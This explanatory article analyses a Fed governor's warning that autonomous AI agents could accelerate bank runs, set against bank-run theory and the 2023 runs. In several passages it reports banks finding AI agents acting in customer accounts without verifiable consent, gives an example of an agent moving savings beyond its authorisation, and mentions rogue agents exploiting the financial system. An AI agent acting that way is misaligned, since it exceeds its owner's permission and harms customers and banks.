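# The Federal Reserve warning of November 2026 that AI agents could speed up bank runs

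## What are bank runs and AI agents?

A bank run happens when many depositors withdraw their money at once because they fear that the bank won't repay them or that other depositors will withdraw first and leave them unpaid. Until now, each depositor had to hear the news, decide to withdraw, and go to a branch or open a banking app. In November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank), warned that AI agents could speed up bank runs. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks, such as transferring money, with little or no human approval of each step. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), Barr is concerned that such software may move deposits faster than banks can respond. His warning is a forecast, and no run caused by AI agents has come to light.

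### Why a bank cannot repay everyone at once

A bank promises depositors their money on demand, then puts most of that money into assets that pay out over years, such as mortgages, business loans and government bonds. The economist Douglas Diamond calls an asset illiquid when selling it today brings in less than the present value of its future payments (*Banks and Liquidity Creation*, 2007). Loans are illiquid because a buyer who has a day to decide cannot tell which borrowers are about to fall behind, and because part of a loan's value may depend on the banker who made it and knows how to collect.

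An invented bank makes the problem concrete. The example bank owes its depositors $100 billion and holds three kinds of asset.

| Asset | Current value | Cash from selling at once |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Bonds, bought for $35 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Loans | $58 billion | $34.8 billion |
| Total | $103 billion | $79.8 billion |

Reserves are money in the bank's account at the Fed, and the bank can pay them out immediately. The bonds have lost value because interest rates rose after the bank bought them, and buyers won't pay full price for an old bond when new ones pay more interest. The loans fetch only 60% of their value if the bank has to sell them quickly.

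Bond losses like that one are common. US banks had $486 billion of paper losses on securities in the third quarter of 2026, down from $684 billion three years earlier, according to EconoTimes' *10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion in Unrealized Losses* (2026). A bank can carry such losses for years if it does not have to sell the securities.

The example bank is solvent at current values: its assets are worth $3 billion more than its liabilities. But if every depositor demands payment on the same day, it can raise only $79.8 billion. It pays claims in full until that money runs out, leaving nothing for the last $20.2 billion. How much a depositor gets back depends on their place in line, so each has a reason to withdraw quickly.

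### Why staying and running can both be reasonable

Suppose a depositor at the example bank expects few others to withdraw. The bank can meet the first $45 billion of withdrawals from reserves and bonds, which would leave it with $58 billion of loans against $55 billion of deposits. Depositors who wait would still be paid, so this depositor gains nothing by leaving early.

Now suppose the same depositor expects many others to withdraw. Once withdrawals pass $45 billion, the bank has to sell $1.67 of loans for every dollar it pays out, and its $3 billion cushion is gone at $49.5 billion. At $60 billion, it has sold $25 billion of loans and has $33 billion left to cover $40 billion of deposits, or 82.5 cents on the dollar. The depositor should therefore withdraw early, even though the facts about the bank are the same as before and only their guess about the others has changed.

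*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) makes this argument and is the standard theory of bank runs. In game theory terms, staying and running are both equilibria, because no depositor gains by doing the opposite of what everyone else does. The bank's investments in the model are riskless but take time to pay off, so a run can destroy an otherwise sound bank.

In Diamond's later version, 100 depositors put in $1 each. The bank's investment returns $2 per dollar if held for two periods, but only the original $1 if the bank cashes it in after one. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and about $1.81 to anyone who waits. Twenty-five depositors turn out to need their money early. Paying them takes $32, the remaining $68 doubles to $136, and the other 75 depositors get their $1.81. But 79 early withdrawals would cost $101.12, more than the bank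 has. A depositor who could wait does better by withdrawing early if they expect more than about 56% of depositors to do so.

Banks make such a fragile promise because people do not know in advance when they will need their money, and they value protection in case they need it early. A bank that paid only $1 to customers who withdrew early would be safe from runs, but its customers could do as well by holding the investment themselves.

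The theory is less definite about what moves depositors from one equilibrium to the other. Diamond and Dybvig list a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, a gloomy government forecast and even sunspots. Nearly everyone must see the trigger and believe that the others have seen it. Diamond points out that a newspaper story about a weak bank could start a run even among readers who know the story is wrong, since they may expect other people to act on it. A stability signal is any such information, true or false, that suggests a bank is in trouble. Diamond also mentions old practical advice that a bank should have a large lobby or fast tellers, because a line that reaches the street is itself a signal to passers-by.

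One defence against a run is for the bank to stop paying out withdrawals. If the example bank could credibly refuse to pay out more than $45 billion, the remaining depositors would have $58 billion of loans backing their $55 billion of claims, and no reason to rush. Diamond and Dybvig show that the threat of suspending withdrawals can prevent a run, as long as the bank knows how many customers need cash. If it doesn't know, it turns away some people who have bills to pay.

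### Runs on sound banks and runs on failing ones

A run can also hit a bank that is going to fail anyway. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Failures*, use two thresholds to distinguish these runs from runs that cause the failure. In the formulas below, D is deposits, C is cash, L is the stated value of loans and ρ is the share of the loans' value that failure destroys. The bank is insolvent, whatever its depositors do, if its loans are worth less than (D − C)/L of their stated value. It is safe from a panic only if they are worth at least (D − C)/((1 − ρ)L) of their stated value. Between the two thresholds, a run causes the failure.

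The example bank's bonds count as cash, since they sell at their current price, and ρ is set at 0.4. The lower threshold is then 55/58, or about 95% of the loans' stated value, and the upper one is 55/34.8, or about 158%. The bank, at 100%, is between them, so it is sound but a panic could still make it fail. Loan losses of a little over $3 billion would push it below the lower threshold, where running is the right choice for each depositor whatever the others do. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of thresholds for a mutual fund in its experiments with AI investors.

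Most banks that failed after a run seem to have been insolvent already. The main evidence comes from *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026), which used records of most US commercial banks from 1863 through 2024 and found that failures with runs were closely tied to weak finances. Creditors of national banks that failed between 1865 and 1934 recovered on average 75% of what they were owed, and slightly less where depositors had withdrawn heavily before the failure. The failure itself may have caused some of that loss, so estimates of how many runs brought down solvent banks depend on how much value failure destroys. If it destroys none, 8% of failures before deposit insurance involved a run on a solvent bank. If it destroys a fifth of the bank's value, the figure is 22%. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, fits the pattern in that it had large losses on long-term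 securities before its depositors ran.

Correia and colleagues find that sound banks did suffer runs but usually survived, because other banks lent to them, investors put in new money, or they suspended payments. These measures take time to arrange. Another reason they give is that many depositors are "sleepy", meaning they react late to bad news or not at all. If customers holding $55 billion at the example bank never react, the rest can withdraw everything they have without forcing the bank to sell any loans. The historical record therefore reflects slow depositors, and it is weaker evidence about what would happen if software watched the bank for them.

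### Deposit insurance

Before the United States had federal deposit insurance, the average failing bank lost 14% of its deposits just before it closed. Since then the figure has been around 2%. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a government agency, insures up to $250,000 per depositor, per insured bank, for each ownership category, as its *Your Insured Deposits* explains. A person with $600,000 in an individual account at one bank therefore has $350,000 uninsured, but could insure the full $600,000 by spreading it evenly over three banks. The insurance covers checking accounts, savings accounts and certificates of deposit, but not mutual funds, shares or crypto assets, even if bought at a bank.

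In the Diamond-Dybvig model, deposit insurance removes the reason to run. A depositor who will be paid in full either way doesn't need to guess what the others will do, and if nobody runs, the insurer may never have to pay. The government can make this promise without setting aside the whole sum because it can tax. The FDIC's fund held $150.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or 1.40% of the deposits it insures.

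Uninsured deposits are the part of a customer's money above the limit. If the example bank failed, a company with $5 million there would be guaranteed $250,000 and would have a claim for the other $4.75 million on the money raised from the bank's assets. Even if it eventually recovered the full amount, that would come too late to pay wages due on Friday. Its finance director has far more reason to act on a rumour than a family with $20,000 in savings, and probably more reason to pay for software that watches for rumours.

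The FDIC reported that uninsured domestic deposits grew by $88.6 billion, or 1.1%, in the third quarter of 2025, which implies a total of roughly $8 trillion. The same calculation for all domestic deposits gives about $18 trillion, though rounding makes that estimate less precise.

### What the Fed does as supervisor and lender

Preventing runs was a large part of the purpose of both the Fed and the FDIC, according to the Richmond Fed, one of the Fed's 12 regional banks. As a supervisor, the Fed checks whether banks can absorb losses and meet withdrawals. Its examiners look at a bank's loans, cash and capital (the owners' money, which takes losses first), and they press managers to fix the weaknesses they find. The Fed shares this work with the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Large banks face additional rules, and the example bank, with more than $100 billion of assets,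 would count as one. The liquidity coverage ratio, for example, requires large banks to hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of assumed outflows. Such supervision is mostly useful before a run starts.

The Fed also lends to banks through its discount window against assets they pledge, so a bank that has good loans but no cash can borrow instead of selling the loans. After paying out its reserves and the proceeds of its bonds, the example bank would still owe $55 billion and hold loans worth $58 billion. If a lender advanced about 95 cents per dollar of those loans, the bank could pay every remaining depositor, and nobody would gain by running. Diamond and Dybvig argue that a central bank can do much the same job as deposit insurance this way, but less reliably, because a lender may refuse while insurance is a binding commitment. Depositors may run simply because they doubt the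 lender, and Diamond and Dybvig cite the 1930s, when the Fed allowed little such borrowing. The money also has to reach the bank before the withdrawals leave it, which depends on how the loan is made.

### What an AI agent does

A customer might give an agent a single instruction, "move my savings if my bank looks unsafe", without specifying which accounts count as savings, where the money should go or what an unsafe bank looks like. The AI model underneath the agent has to fill in those details. It might pick the bank's share price, news reports, social media posts and published accounts as the things to check. The agent would then repeat those checks every few minutes, including at night.

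Suppose the bank's shares drop 15% one morning and a news site reports that large customers are leaving. Neither is conclusive, because share prices can fall for ordinary reasons and the report may be wrong. But as in Diamond's newspaper example, even a wrong report is a reason to withdraw if other customers, or their agents, will act on it. If the model's output is that the condition has been met, the agent logs in to the bank or sends an order through a connection that the bank or a payment company provides. It transfers the money to an account elsewhere and notifies the customer afterwards. The customer makes no further decision after typing the instruction, possibly months earlier.

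A chatbot that only gives advice would not transfer the money. It might give the customer the same assessment of the bank in the same few seconds, but the customer would still have to read it, believe it, log in and send the money. Some customers would do so within minutes or later in the day, but many would never do it.

An ordinary scheduled transfer needs nobody present, but it involves no judgement. A standing order to move $500 on the first of each month goes through whether the bank is thriving or collapsing. A customer could set a rule that more closely resembles an agent, such as moving everything if the share price falls by 20%, but the trigger is fixed in advance and cannot respond to a rumour that never mentions the share price. Lisa Cook, also a Fed governor, makes a similar distinction for trading software in *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial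 System* (2026). She describes traditional algorithms as fast but "relatively rigid and hard coded", while she says newer AI can adapt to market conditions and analyse text.

The line between chatbots and agents is not sharp. An agent that prepares a transfer but waits for the customer to approve it on a phone removes only some of the delay that remains with a chatbot. How much an agent could speed up a run therefore depends heavily on how many approvals its users and their banks require.

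The effect of AI agents on bank runs also depends on how many people instruct an agent to move their savings. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, counts depositor inertia among the obstacles to a mass withdrawal by Meta Muse or any other AI agent. Most customers who never move their savings themselves may never ask software to do it. For those who do ask, inertia has the opposite effect, because the instruction stays in force until they remember to cancel it.

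## What did the Fed say in November 2026?

Michael Barr gave his warning in Milan on 16 November 2026, at the seventh annual conference on AI in finance held by the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists. He told the audience that the speech, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), was his fourth within a year solely about AI.

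Barr also raised risks other than bank runs. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), he worried that trading models could move in a herd, that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets, that attackers or rogue agents could exploit weak points in the financial system, and that AI could reinforce bias in consumer lending. EconoTimes reports that he also thought AI could make finance more efficient and give more people access to it.

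### The passage on runs

The passage on runs is two sentences long and is reprinted in *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission* (2026), by Jeff Charles of the news site Townhall. Barr first claims that agents "may accelerate deposit outflows during stress periods". This means agents would speed up withdrawals that are already under way, for example after a bank has taken losses or a rumour has spread. He does not claim here that agents would start a run on a healthy bank in quiet times.

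He then contrasts agents with the days when "customers once needed to execute transfers", though most depositors probably still make their own. He says only that agents "could instantaneously detect yield differentials or stability signals", which are two different reasons to leave a bank. A yield differential is the gap between the interest a deposit earns now and what it could earn elsewhere. A customer who earns 1% and could earn 4% has a reason to move at any time, whatever other customers do. A customer who sees a stability signal, such as a rumour, has to guess how everyone else will react. Only withdrawals driven by that fear are a run in the usual sense. The two can reinforce each other, though, since a bank that is losing deposits to better rates may start to look weak.

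After detecting the signal, the agents "autonomously move funds at high speed". The word "autonomously" excludes agents that wait for their owner to approve a transfer.

He fears agents "potentially accelerating runs that unfold in minutes". This could mean either that runs already take minutes and agents would shorten them further, or that agents would speed up a run until it took only minutes. Most news outlets chose the second reading, which makes more sense because even the runs of 2023 took hours or days.

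Barr did not say how many minutes this might take or how much money it might involve. At the example bank, customers would have to withdraw $1.5 billion a minute to drain its $15 billion of reserves in ten minutes. At that rate, withdrawals would reach $45 billion after half an hour, and the bank would have to start selling loans at a loss. Withdrawing $45 billion would take 9,000 companies with $5 million each, or 2.25 million families with $20,000 each.

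Barr's last clause describes such runs as "overwhelming traditional liquidity management and regulatory intervention timelines". Liquidity management means having cash ready when customers ask for it. A bank's treasury staff raise cash by selling bonds, borrowing from other banks or pledging assets to the Fed for a loan. Regulatory intervention ranges from lending through the discount window to closing the bank. Bank staff and officials have to make these decisions, and they need time to find out what is happening. The concern is therefore more about timing than the quality of a bank's assets.

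The scenario also requires many agents to act within the same few minutes, a condition Barr does not state in those two sentences. The AI news blog Bot Mutiny includes it in its summary, *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026), where the run develops in minutes if many agents act together. Barr did discuss AI systems acting alike, but in connection with trading. According to EconoTimes, he said that traders relying on a small group of models trained on overlapping data could react to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated input could then disrupt markets more broadly. He added that traders do not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously. In his passage on deposits, he did not say how many customers let an agent handle their savings.

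### What banks have already found

Barr said major banks already report finding AI agents "attempting to take actions in retail customer accounts" when the banks cannot "verify authenticity, consent, and alignment with customer instructions". This means the banks cannot confirm that the software is what it presents itself to be, that the customer has allowed it into the account, or that the customer wanted the particular action. For example, a customer might authorise an agent to pay the electricity bill and then find that it has moved their savings.

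The evidence is second-hand and thin. Charles notes that Barr did not name the banks, and Bot Mutiny points out that he did not say how many accounts were affected or give a measured frequency. "Attempting" leaves open whether any agent succeeded, and "actions" could mean anything from checking a balance to emptying an account. Customers may also have consented even where the bank could not verify it. Some of these agents may belong to fraudsters, and others to customers who gave the software their password.

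Agents cannot speed up a run unless they can access accounts, and the banks' reports suggest that some are trying. But the reports contain nothing about deposits leaving a bank. They also concern retail accounts, where insurance usually covers the whole balance. Barr reported nothing about agents in business accounts, which hold more of the uninsured money.

Even legitimate agents acting for real customers could accelerate a run, according to Reuters' summary of the speech. Barr called for safeguards including strict authentication and explicit consent for specific actions. These would help against fraud, but they would not remove this danger. An agent that had proved its identity and was doing exactly what its owner had authorized would pass both checks, and it would be among the quickest to withdraw during a run.

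### One governor's view

Barr is one of seven members of the Fed's Board of Governors, which writes rules for banks by majority vote. His speech does not commit the other governors to anything or require banks to do anything, though EconoTimes put "Fed Warns" in its headline and many readers will have taken the speech for an official position. Governors usually state in a footnote that they are giving their own views. In the Federal Reserve text of a February 2025 speech, Barr's footnote describes the views as "my own" and "not necessarily those of my colleagues".

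He does know the subject better than most governors. When he gave that earlier speech, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), he was still the Board's vice chair for supervision, who leads its oversight of banks, and he had held the post during the bank failures of March 2023. By November 2025 he was an ordinary governor. Michelle Bowman had the supervision job by May 2026, when she gave the speech *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026) at a regulators' roundtable on cybersecurity and risk management. The same warning from Bowman would have been a stronger sign that new rules were coming.

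Other senior officials also discussed AI that week, but the coverage doesn't report them mentioning bank runs. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, was about to open a conference in San Francisco that, according to Reuters, covered productivity, jobs and the wider economy. EconoTimes reported Barr's remarks alongside those of Boris Vujčić, vice president of the European Central Bank, who was concerned about the spread of AI funding into debt markets, cyberattacks, and banks' dependence on a few technology suppliers. EconoTimes doesn't list depositors' agents among his concerns.

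Some coverage overstated the warning. Bloomberg kept close to Barr's meaning, writing that agents could "speed" stampedes out of banks. The crypto group Apex Fusion, promoting a comment by its chief executive, wrote that agents could "trigger" runs in minutes, which makes them a cause of runs rather than something that speeds them up. Charles wrote in his headline that AI can access accounts without permission, but Barr had said only that banks could not verify permission. The Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞) likewise called the agents' actions unauthorised in *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026).

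Charles also cited crypto industry figures alongside the speech, including more than 138 million transactions by AI bots through a payment protocol from the crypto exchange Coinbase. These transactions are evidence that software can make payments without a person approving each one, but they are little evidence about bank deposits, which customers reach through their bank's own logins and checks.

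### The Financial Stability Report of 13 November

The Board assesses the financial system twice a year in its Financial Stability Report. It published the latest edition on Friday 13 November, three days before the speech. Newsroom America's *Federal Reserve Board Publishes Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the report as the Board's current assessment of the system's resilience, so it has an institutional weight that a governor's speech does not.

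Much of the coverage connected the speech to the report's finding that 87% of the market contacts surveyed cited AI as a salient risk to the financial system. The figure had been 50% in spring 2026, according to International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026). Federal Reserve figures show 9% in spring 2025 and 30% that autumn.

These percentages come from very few people. New York Fed staff asked professionals at banks, broker-dealers, investment funds and similar firms. They asked 20 contacts for the May 2026 edition, according to the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System*, so the 50% was ten people. A year before the latest survey, they asked 23.

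The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險* gives the other leading answers in the latest survey as a fall in the price of risky assets (52% of contacts), higher long-term interest rates (48%), cyberattacks (43%) and the sustainability of government debt (43%). The smallest panel that can produce all of these percentages, along with the 87% for AI, is 23 people, about the same size as the earlier panel. With a panel that size, 20 people would have cited AI, a big change from 10 out of 20 half a year earlier. Still, the New York Fed picks whom to ask and the panel's size varies, so the survey is closer to a set of conversations with insiders than to a poll.

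The contacts' reasons included cyberattacks, the complicated financing of AI projects, and the chance that disappointing AI earnings would drag down the whole stock market. Neither Reuters nor 信報財經新聞 lists agents withdrawing deposits among those reasons. Reuters treats faster bank runs as one of several worries that Barr added to the ones in the report. The contacts answered in September and October, so they cannot have been reacting to his speech.

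The Board's own discussion of AI in the report was mostly about money going into the industry. Companies had issued $680 billion of debt for data centres and other advanced computing by October 2026, about five times the total for 2023, according to 信報財經新聞. The Board was concerned about "circular financing", in which large cloud companies and chip designers guarantee or otherwise support the borrowing of smaller firms and also buy shares in them. In a downturn, the large companies might absorb the losses and protect everyone else, or they might owe far more than their balance sheets show.

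A crash in AI investments could hurt a bank that had lent to the industry, and depositors might then have good reason to leave, even if they all still used branches. The 87% figure therefore measures worry about AI in general and is not evidence for Barr's scenario. It also doesn't support the International Business Times headline that the contacts think AI is the biggest threat, because each contact could name several risks, and naming one doesn't show how large they think it is.

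The Board's November 2025 report mentioned depositor runs as a possible consequence of a cyberattack on the financial system. It also warned that an attack on a critical supplier could affect many institutions at once. Barr described a different mechanism, in which customers choose to use the software and it works as intended.

### Earlier warnings

The idea that agents could speed up runs had come up in Congress at least eleven months before the Milan speech. Citizen Portal's *Lawmakers and experts warn agentic AI could accelerate bank runs* (2025), dated 12 December 2025, summarises a hearing of the House Financial Services Committee at which several members raised AI's effect on the speed of markets and on depositors' behaviour. Lawmakers and witnesses urged regulators to study the question. An AI system wrote the summary, so it is more reliable as evidence that the subject came up than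 as a record of anyone's exact words.

The trade paper American Banker published Crosman's survey of expert opinion on the subject on 1 October 2026, six weeks before Barr spoke. Her experts doubted that agents would empty consumers' accounts "any time soon", citing technical hurdles as well as the inertia of depositors. Barr gave no date, so he and the experts may not disagree by much. An agent that cannot get past a bank's login page this year may do so in two years, and Barr was arguing for safeguards before that happens.

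Barr had been speaking about AI since at least February 2025, when he described two hypothetical scenarios for its effect on the economy to the Council on Foreign Relations in New York. That November he gave a speech in Singapore, *AI and central banking* (2025), about how central banks use the technology and what it might mean for finance. He counted seven speeches by Fed governors over the previous year with "AI" in the title, and he traced the Fed's interest back to 1997, when Governor Susan Phillips mentioned the use of AI in consumer loan decisions, according to the Federal Reserve text. In Milan he added that banks were finding agents at work in their customers' accounts, which is the most concrete claim in the speech and the hardest for outsiders to check.

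## How fast did depositors leave in 2023, and why?

The nearest precedent for Barr's scenario is the run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, when customers tried to withdraw about 85% of the bank's deposits within two days. Barr led the Fed's review of the failure, published that April. Those customers acted without AI agents, so the run is a baseline for judging how much agents could speed one up.

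### Why the bank was weak

Silicon Valley Bank specialised in start-ups. It served nearly half of US technology and life sciences companies with venture capital funding, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the review. Such a company raises a large sum from investors, deposits it and spends it over the next few years. During the technology boom, the bank's deposits grew from $103.2 billion in 2020 to $191.4 billion in 2021, according to the Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Many balances were far above the insurance limit, and at the end of 2022 about 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, against 41% at other large banks.

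The bank put much of this money into government bonds and mortgage securities that would not mature for many years. These carried little risk of default but paid a fixed rate of interest. The securities that the bank meant to hold to maturity had an average duration of 6.2 years, so they lost roughly 6% of their value for each percentage point that interest rates rose. Rates went from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December. By the end of that year, the paper loss on these securities was $15.2 billion, and the bank had only $15.5 billion in capital. Accounting rules let the bank value them at what it had paid, but if it sold any, it would generally have to revalue all of them.

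The bank's managers made the problem worse. In 2022 they removed the hedges that protected it against rising rates, because they expected rates to fall. When the bank's model showed too much interest rate risk, they changed its assumption about how long customers would keep their money there.

The Federal Reserve also criticised its own supervisors. They had 31 open findings against Silicon Valley Bank when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. They had spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement action, but the bank failed before they delivered it. The liquidity coverage ratio, which requires banks to hold a minimum amount of easily sold assets, did not yet apply to the bank. Under the rules in force before 2019, it would have applied in full, and the bank would have been about 9% short of the requirement in December 2022.

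### From 8 to 10 March

On Wednesday 8 March, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion. It also said it planned to raise $2.25 billion from investors and borrow more. Uninsured depositors took this as a sign of distress. The timing was unlucky, since Silvergate, a bank for crypto companies, announced the same day that it would close. People the inspector general interviewed thought the bank should have described what it had already done rather than what it intended to do. They also said its managers had counted on loyalty to keep customers at the bank.

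On Thursday 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, which was 25% of its $166 billion of deposits and nearly three times its capital. By the close of business, the bank had a cash balance of minus $958 million, according to an order from California's banking regulator that Fortune (2023) reported. Washington Mutual, a much larger bank, had lost less than half as much over 16 days in 2008.

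Between Thursday evening and Friday morning, the bank told supervisors that it expected depositors to withdraw more than $100 billion on Friday, another 60% of its deposits. It could not borrow enough in time, and the regulator closed it that morning. The 85% figure therefore combines money that left the bank with withdrawal requests it never paid.

At the same pace, depositors would withdraw $25 billion from the example bank on the first day, which the bank could pay from its reserves and by selling some bonds. They would try to withdraw another $60 billion the next day, bringing the total to $85 billion, more than the $79.8 billion the bank could raise by selling everything it owns.

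Even this run was slow compared with one that unfolds in minutes. If customers withdrew the $42 billion evenly over ten hours, they took about 0.04% of the bank's deposits each minute. To drain the example bank's reserves in ten minutes, customers would have to withdraw 1.5% of its deposits each minute, about 35 times as fast.

### Other runs, in 2023 and before

The other runs of March 2023 varied in speed. Customers of Signature Bank in New York withdrew 20% of its deposits within hours on 10 March. First Republic, a San Francisco bank, lost 14% on the first day, 23% on the next business day and another 20% over the rest of the run. The table takes its figures from the economist Jonathan Rose's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (St. Louis Fed, 2023), which compares these runs with earlier ones.

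| Bank | Run began | Share lost | Time taken | Share of deposits insured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | May 1984 | 30% | 7 business days | 15% |
| Washington Mutual | September 2008 | 10% | 12 business days | 74% |
| Silicon Valley Bank | 9 March 2023 | 25%, with another 62% due to leave the next day | 1 day | 6% |
| Signature Bank | 10 March 2023 | 20%, with another 9% due to leave the next business day | 1 day | 10% |
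| First Republic | 10 March 2023 | 57% | 5 to 10 business days | 32% |

Continental Illinois lost about 4% of its funding per business day on average, so Silicon Valley Bank lost funding six times as fast on 9 March. The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because Continental must have lost more than 4% on its worst day. Washington Mutual lost less than 1% a day. Most of its deposits were insured, which may explain why its customers left more slowly, but Continental's depositors had almost as little insurance as Signature's and still took much longer to leave.

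In a passage quoted by The Stack, the Fed's review said that social media, technology and a concentrated, closely connected group of depositors together "may have fundamentally changed the speed of bank runs". If slow technology was what held depositors back in the past, then better technology, including AI agents, should speed up runs at every bank. The risk is lower for banks with more varied customers if connections between depositors mattered most.

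### A small number of large depositors

Large withdrawals leave a record because the money usually has to go to another bank. In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) tracked these transfers through Fedwire, the Fed's system for large payments between banks, which carries more than $4 trillion a day. Their data included the time, amount, sending bank and receiving bank for each transfer, but not the customer's name.

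Payments go up and down on ordinary days too, so they needed a way to tell a run from a busy day. For each bank and day they calculated a score:

z = (n − μ) / σ

Here n is the bank's net payments received that day, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of its daily net payments over the year to February 2023. If a bank's net payments average zero with a standard deviation of $100 million, a net outflow of $500 million gives a score of −5. They counted a run when the score fell below −5 on any day from 9 to 14 March, and they left out banks that had reached such scores during the previous year. Of the 663 banks that sent enough payments to analyse, 22 had a run. Five had one on Friday 10 March and 19 on Monday 13 March, including some on both days. The worst-hit banks lost as much as 10% of their assets in one day.

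On those days, the banks sent out roughly 300% more money than usual but only about 20% more payments, so a small number of very large transfers accounts for most of the outflow. Cipriani and colleagues found almost no sign of a run when they repeated the test on the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a slower system that handles payroll, bills and most transfers that households make between their own accounts. Their data cover only the roughly 60% of ACH payments that the Fed processes. They also acknowledge that households might have joined the run later if the government had not guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature on Sunday 12 March.

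The run on Signature consisted of only 1,600 withdrawals, averaging $11.6 million each. At Silicon Valley Bank, the ten largest depositors held an average of $1.3 billion each. If withdrawals from the example bank averaged the same size as Signature's, about 3,900 of them would force it to start selling loans.

These findings make Barr's evidence about agents in retail accounts less alarming, since retail customers hardly took part in the runs of 2023.

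### Depositors who knew each other

According to the St. Louis Fed study, the biggest difference from earlier runs was the links between depositors. Continental's depositors, like Silicon Valley Bank's, were mostly large and uninsured, but they came from many industries. Many of Silicon Valley Bank's customers had the same venture capital investors, who reportedly advised them to withdraw. The customers also contacted each other by phone and on social media. An investor who lost confidence in the bank could therefore prompt many companies to withdraw within hours, without each of them studying the bank's accounts.

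Signature and Silvergate had many crypto firms among their depositors. Each bank ran a network on which these clients could pay each other in real time, so they were used to moving money quickly and could see when others stopped doing business there. Silvergate lost 52% of its deposits in late 2022, which Rose estimates may have taken about a week. Even customers used to instant payments took days to leave, but Silvergate's network only moved money between its own clients, so a firm withdrawing money from the bank had to use another route.

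The runs also spread to banks that did not share Silicon Valley Bank's customers, so connections explain only part of what happened. Cipriani and colleagues find that banks with less capital and with larger, more concentrated uninsured deposits were more likely to have a run, but many banks that looked worse on these measures had none. Having publicly traded shares made a run much more likely, which suggests that depositors were reacting to a signal they knew others could see. Most of the withdrawals on Friday 10 March came after the FDIC announced that Silicon Valley Bank had failed. Diamond and Dybvig list a run at another bank as one of the triggers for a run.

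### Electronic banking

Large companies could move money quickly long before smartphones, so smartphones may not fully explain the speed of the 2023 runs. By the late 1970s, these companies could order transfers from their own computer terminals, and a wire through the Fed took only a few minutes. Irvine Sprague, an FDIC official at the time, called Continental's 1984 collapse a "lightning fast electronic run". The bank's lobby was calm while staff in the wire room watched the orders come in, and some of them cried. Wire transfers were important even in the runs of the 1930s.

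Rose concludes that newer technology may have let households and small businesses withdraw their money a few hours, or a day or two, sooner. It made less difference to the large companies that withdrew most of the money. In the 1970s, a cheque took slightly less than two days on average to clear, so slow payments cannot explain why a run took weeks.

By contrast, Benmelech, Yang and Zator (2023) found that banks with fewer branches and more investment in IT lost more deposits in the first quarter of 2023, according to the summary by Cipriani and colleagues. But banks with few branches may also attract different customers, such as technology companies with large balances, so the comparison cannot easily separate the effect of an app from the effect of the people who chose to use it. The result also covers a whole quarter, so it provides little evidence about whether withdrawals took minutes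 or days.

### Twitter

Patrick McHenry, then chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, called the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank "the first Twitter fueled bank run". The order of events on 9 March makes this plausible. *Twitter played a role in the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank* (Cookson and Schiller, 2023) reports that posts containing SIVB, the bank's stock ticker, jumped at about 9 a.m. Eastern time. Posts using the bank's name rose about two and a half hours later. Investors seem to have been discussing the bank before the wider public was.

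The posts could have been a result of the run rather than a cause, since people talk about banks that are in trouble. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) therefore measured how much attention each bank had received on Twitter before the run began. The third of banks with the most attention lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run than the others did, and bond losses and uninsured deposits did not explain the difference. In the hourly data, heavy discussion of a bank also predicted falls in its share price, especially if the bank already had large losses or many uninsured deposits.

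This evidence is limited because a bank's shares can fall sharply without a run. By Cipriani and colleagues' count, only nine of the 30 banks whose shares fell by more than 20% had a run, and four of the 22 banks that had runs were not publicly traded. Cookson and colleagues also found that banks with more Twitter exposure lost more uninsured deposits in the first quarter of 2023. This result is more direct, but it doesn't show whether Twitter made depositors leave hours earlier or made more of them leave over the following weeks. The study also cannot rule out that banks with a large Twitter following had unusually alert customers to begin with.

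Social media probably helped spread the alarm, but it seems to have worked mainly through connections depositors already had. Start-up founders who shared investors had a reason to take each other's warnings seriously.

### Which of these causes agents would change

If every company with an account at Silicon Valley Bank had used an AI agent in March 2023, the agents could have changed how long customers took to notice the news, decide what to do and order a transfer. The bank would still have had the same bond losses, which came from its investments and rising interest rates, and the same concentration of start-ups among its customers.

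Some customers took at least half a day to notice the news. The bank made its announcement on Wednesday, but the jump in Twitter posts came on Thursday morning. An agent that checked the bank's announcements every few minutes could have alerted its owner on Wednesday, so the owner would not have had to wait for an investor's warning.

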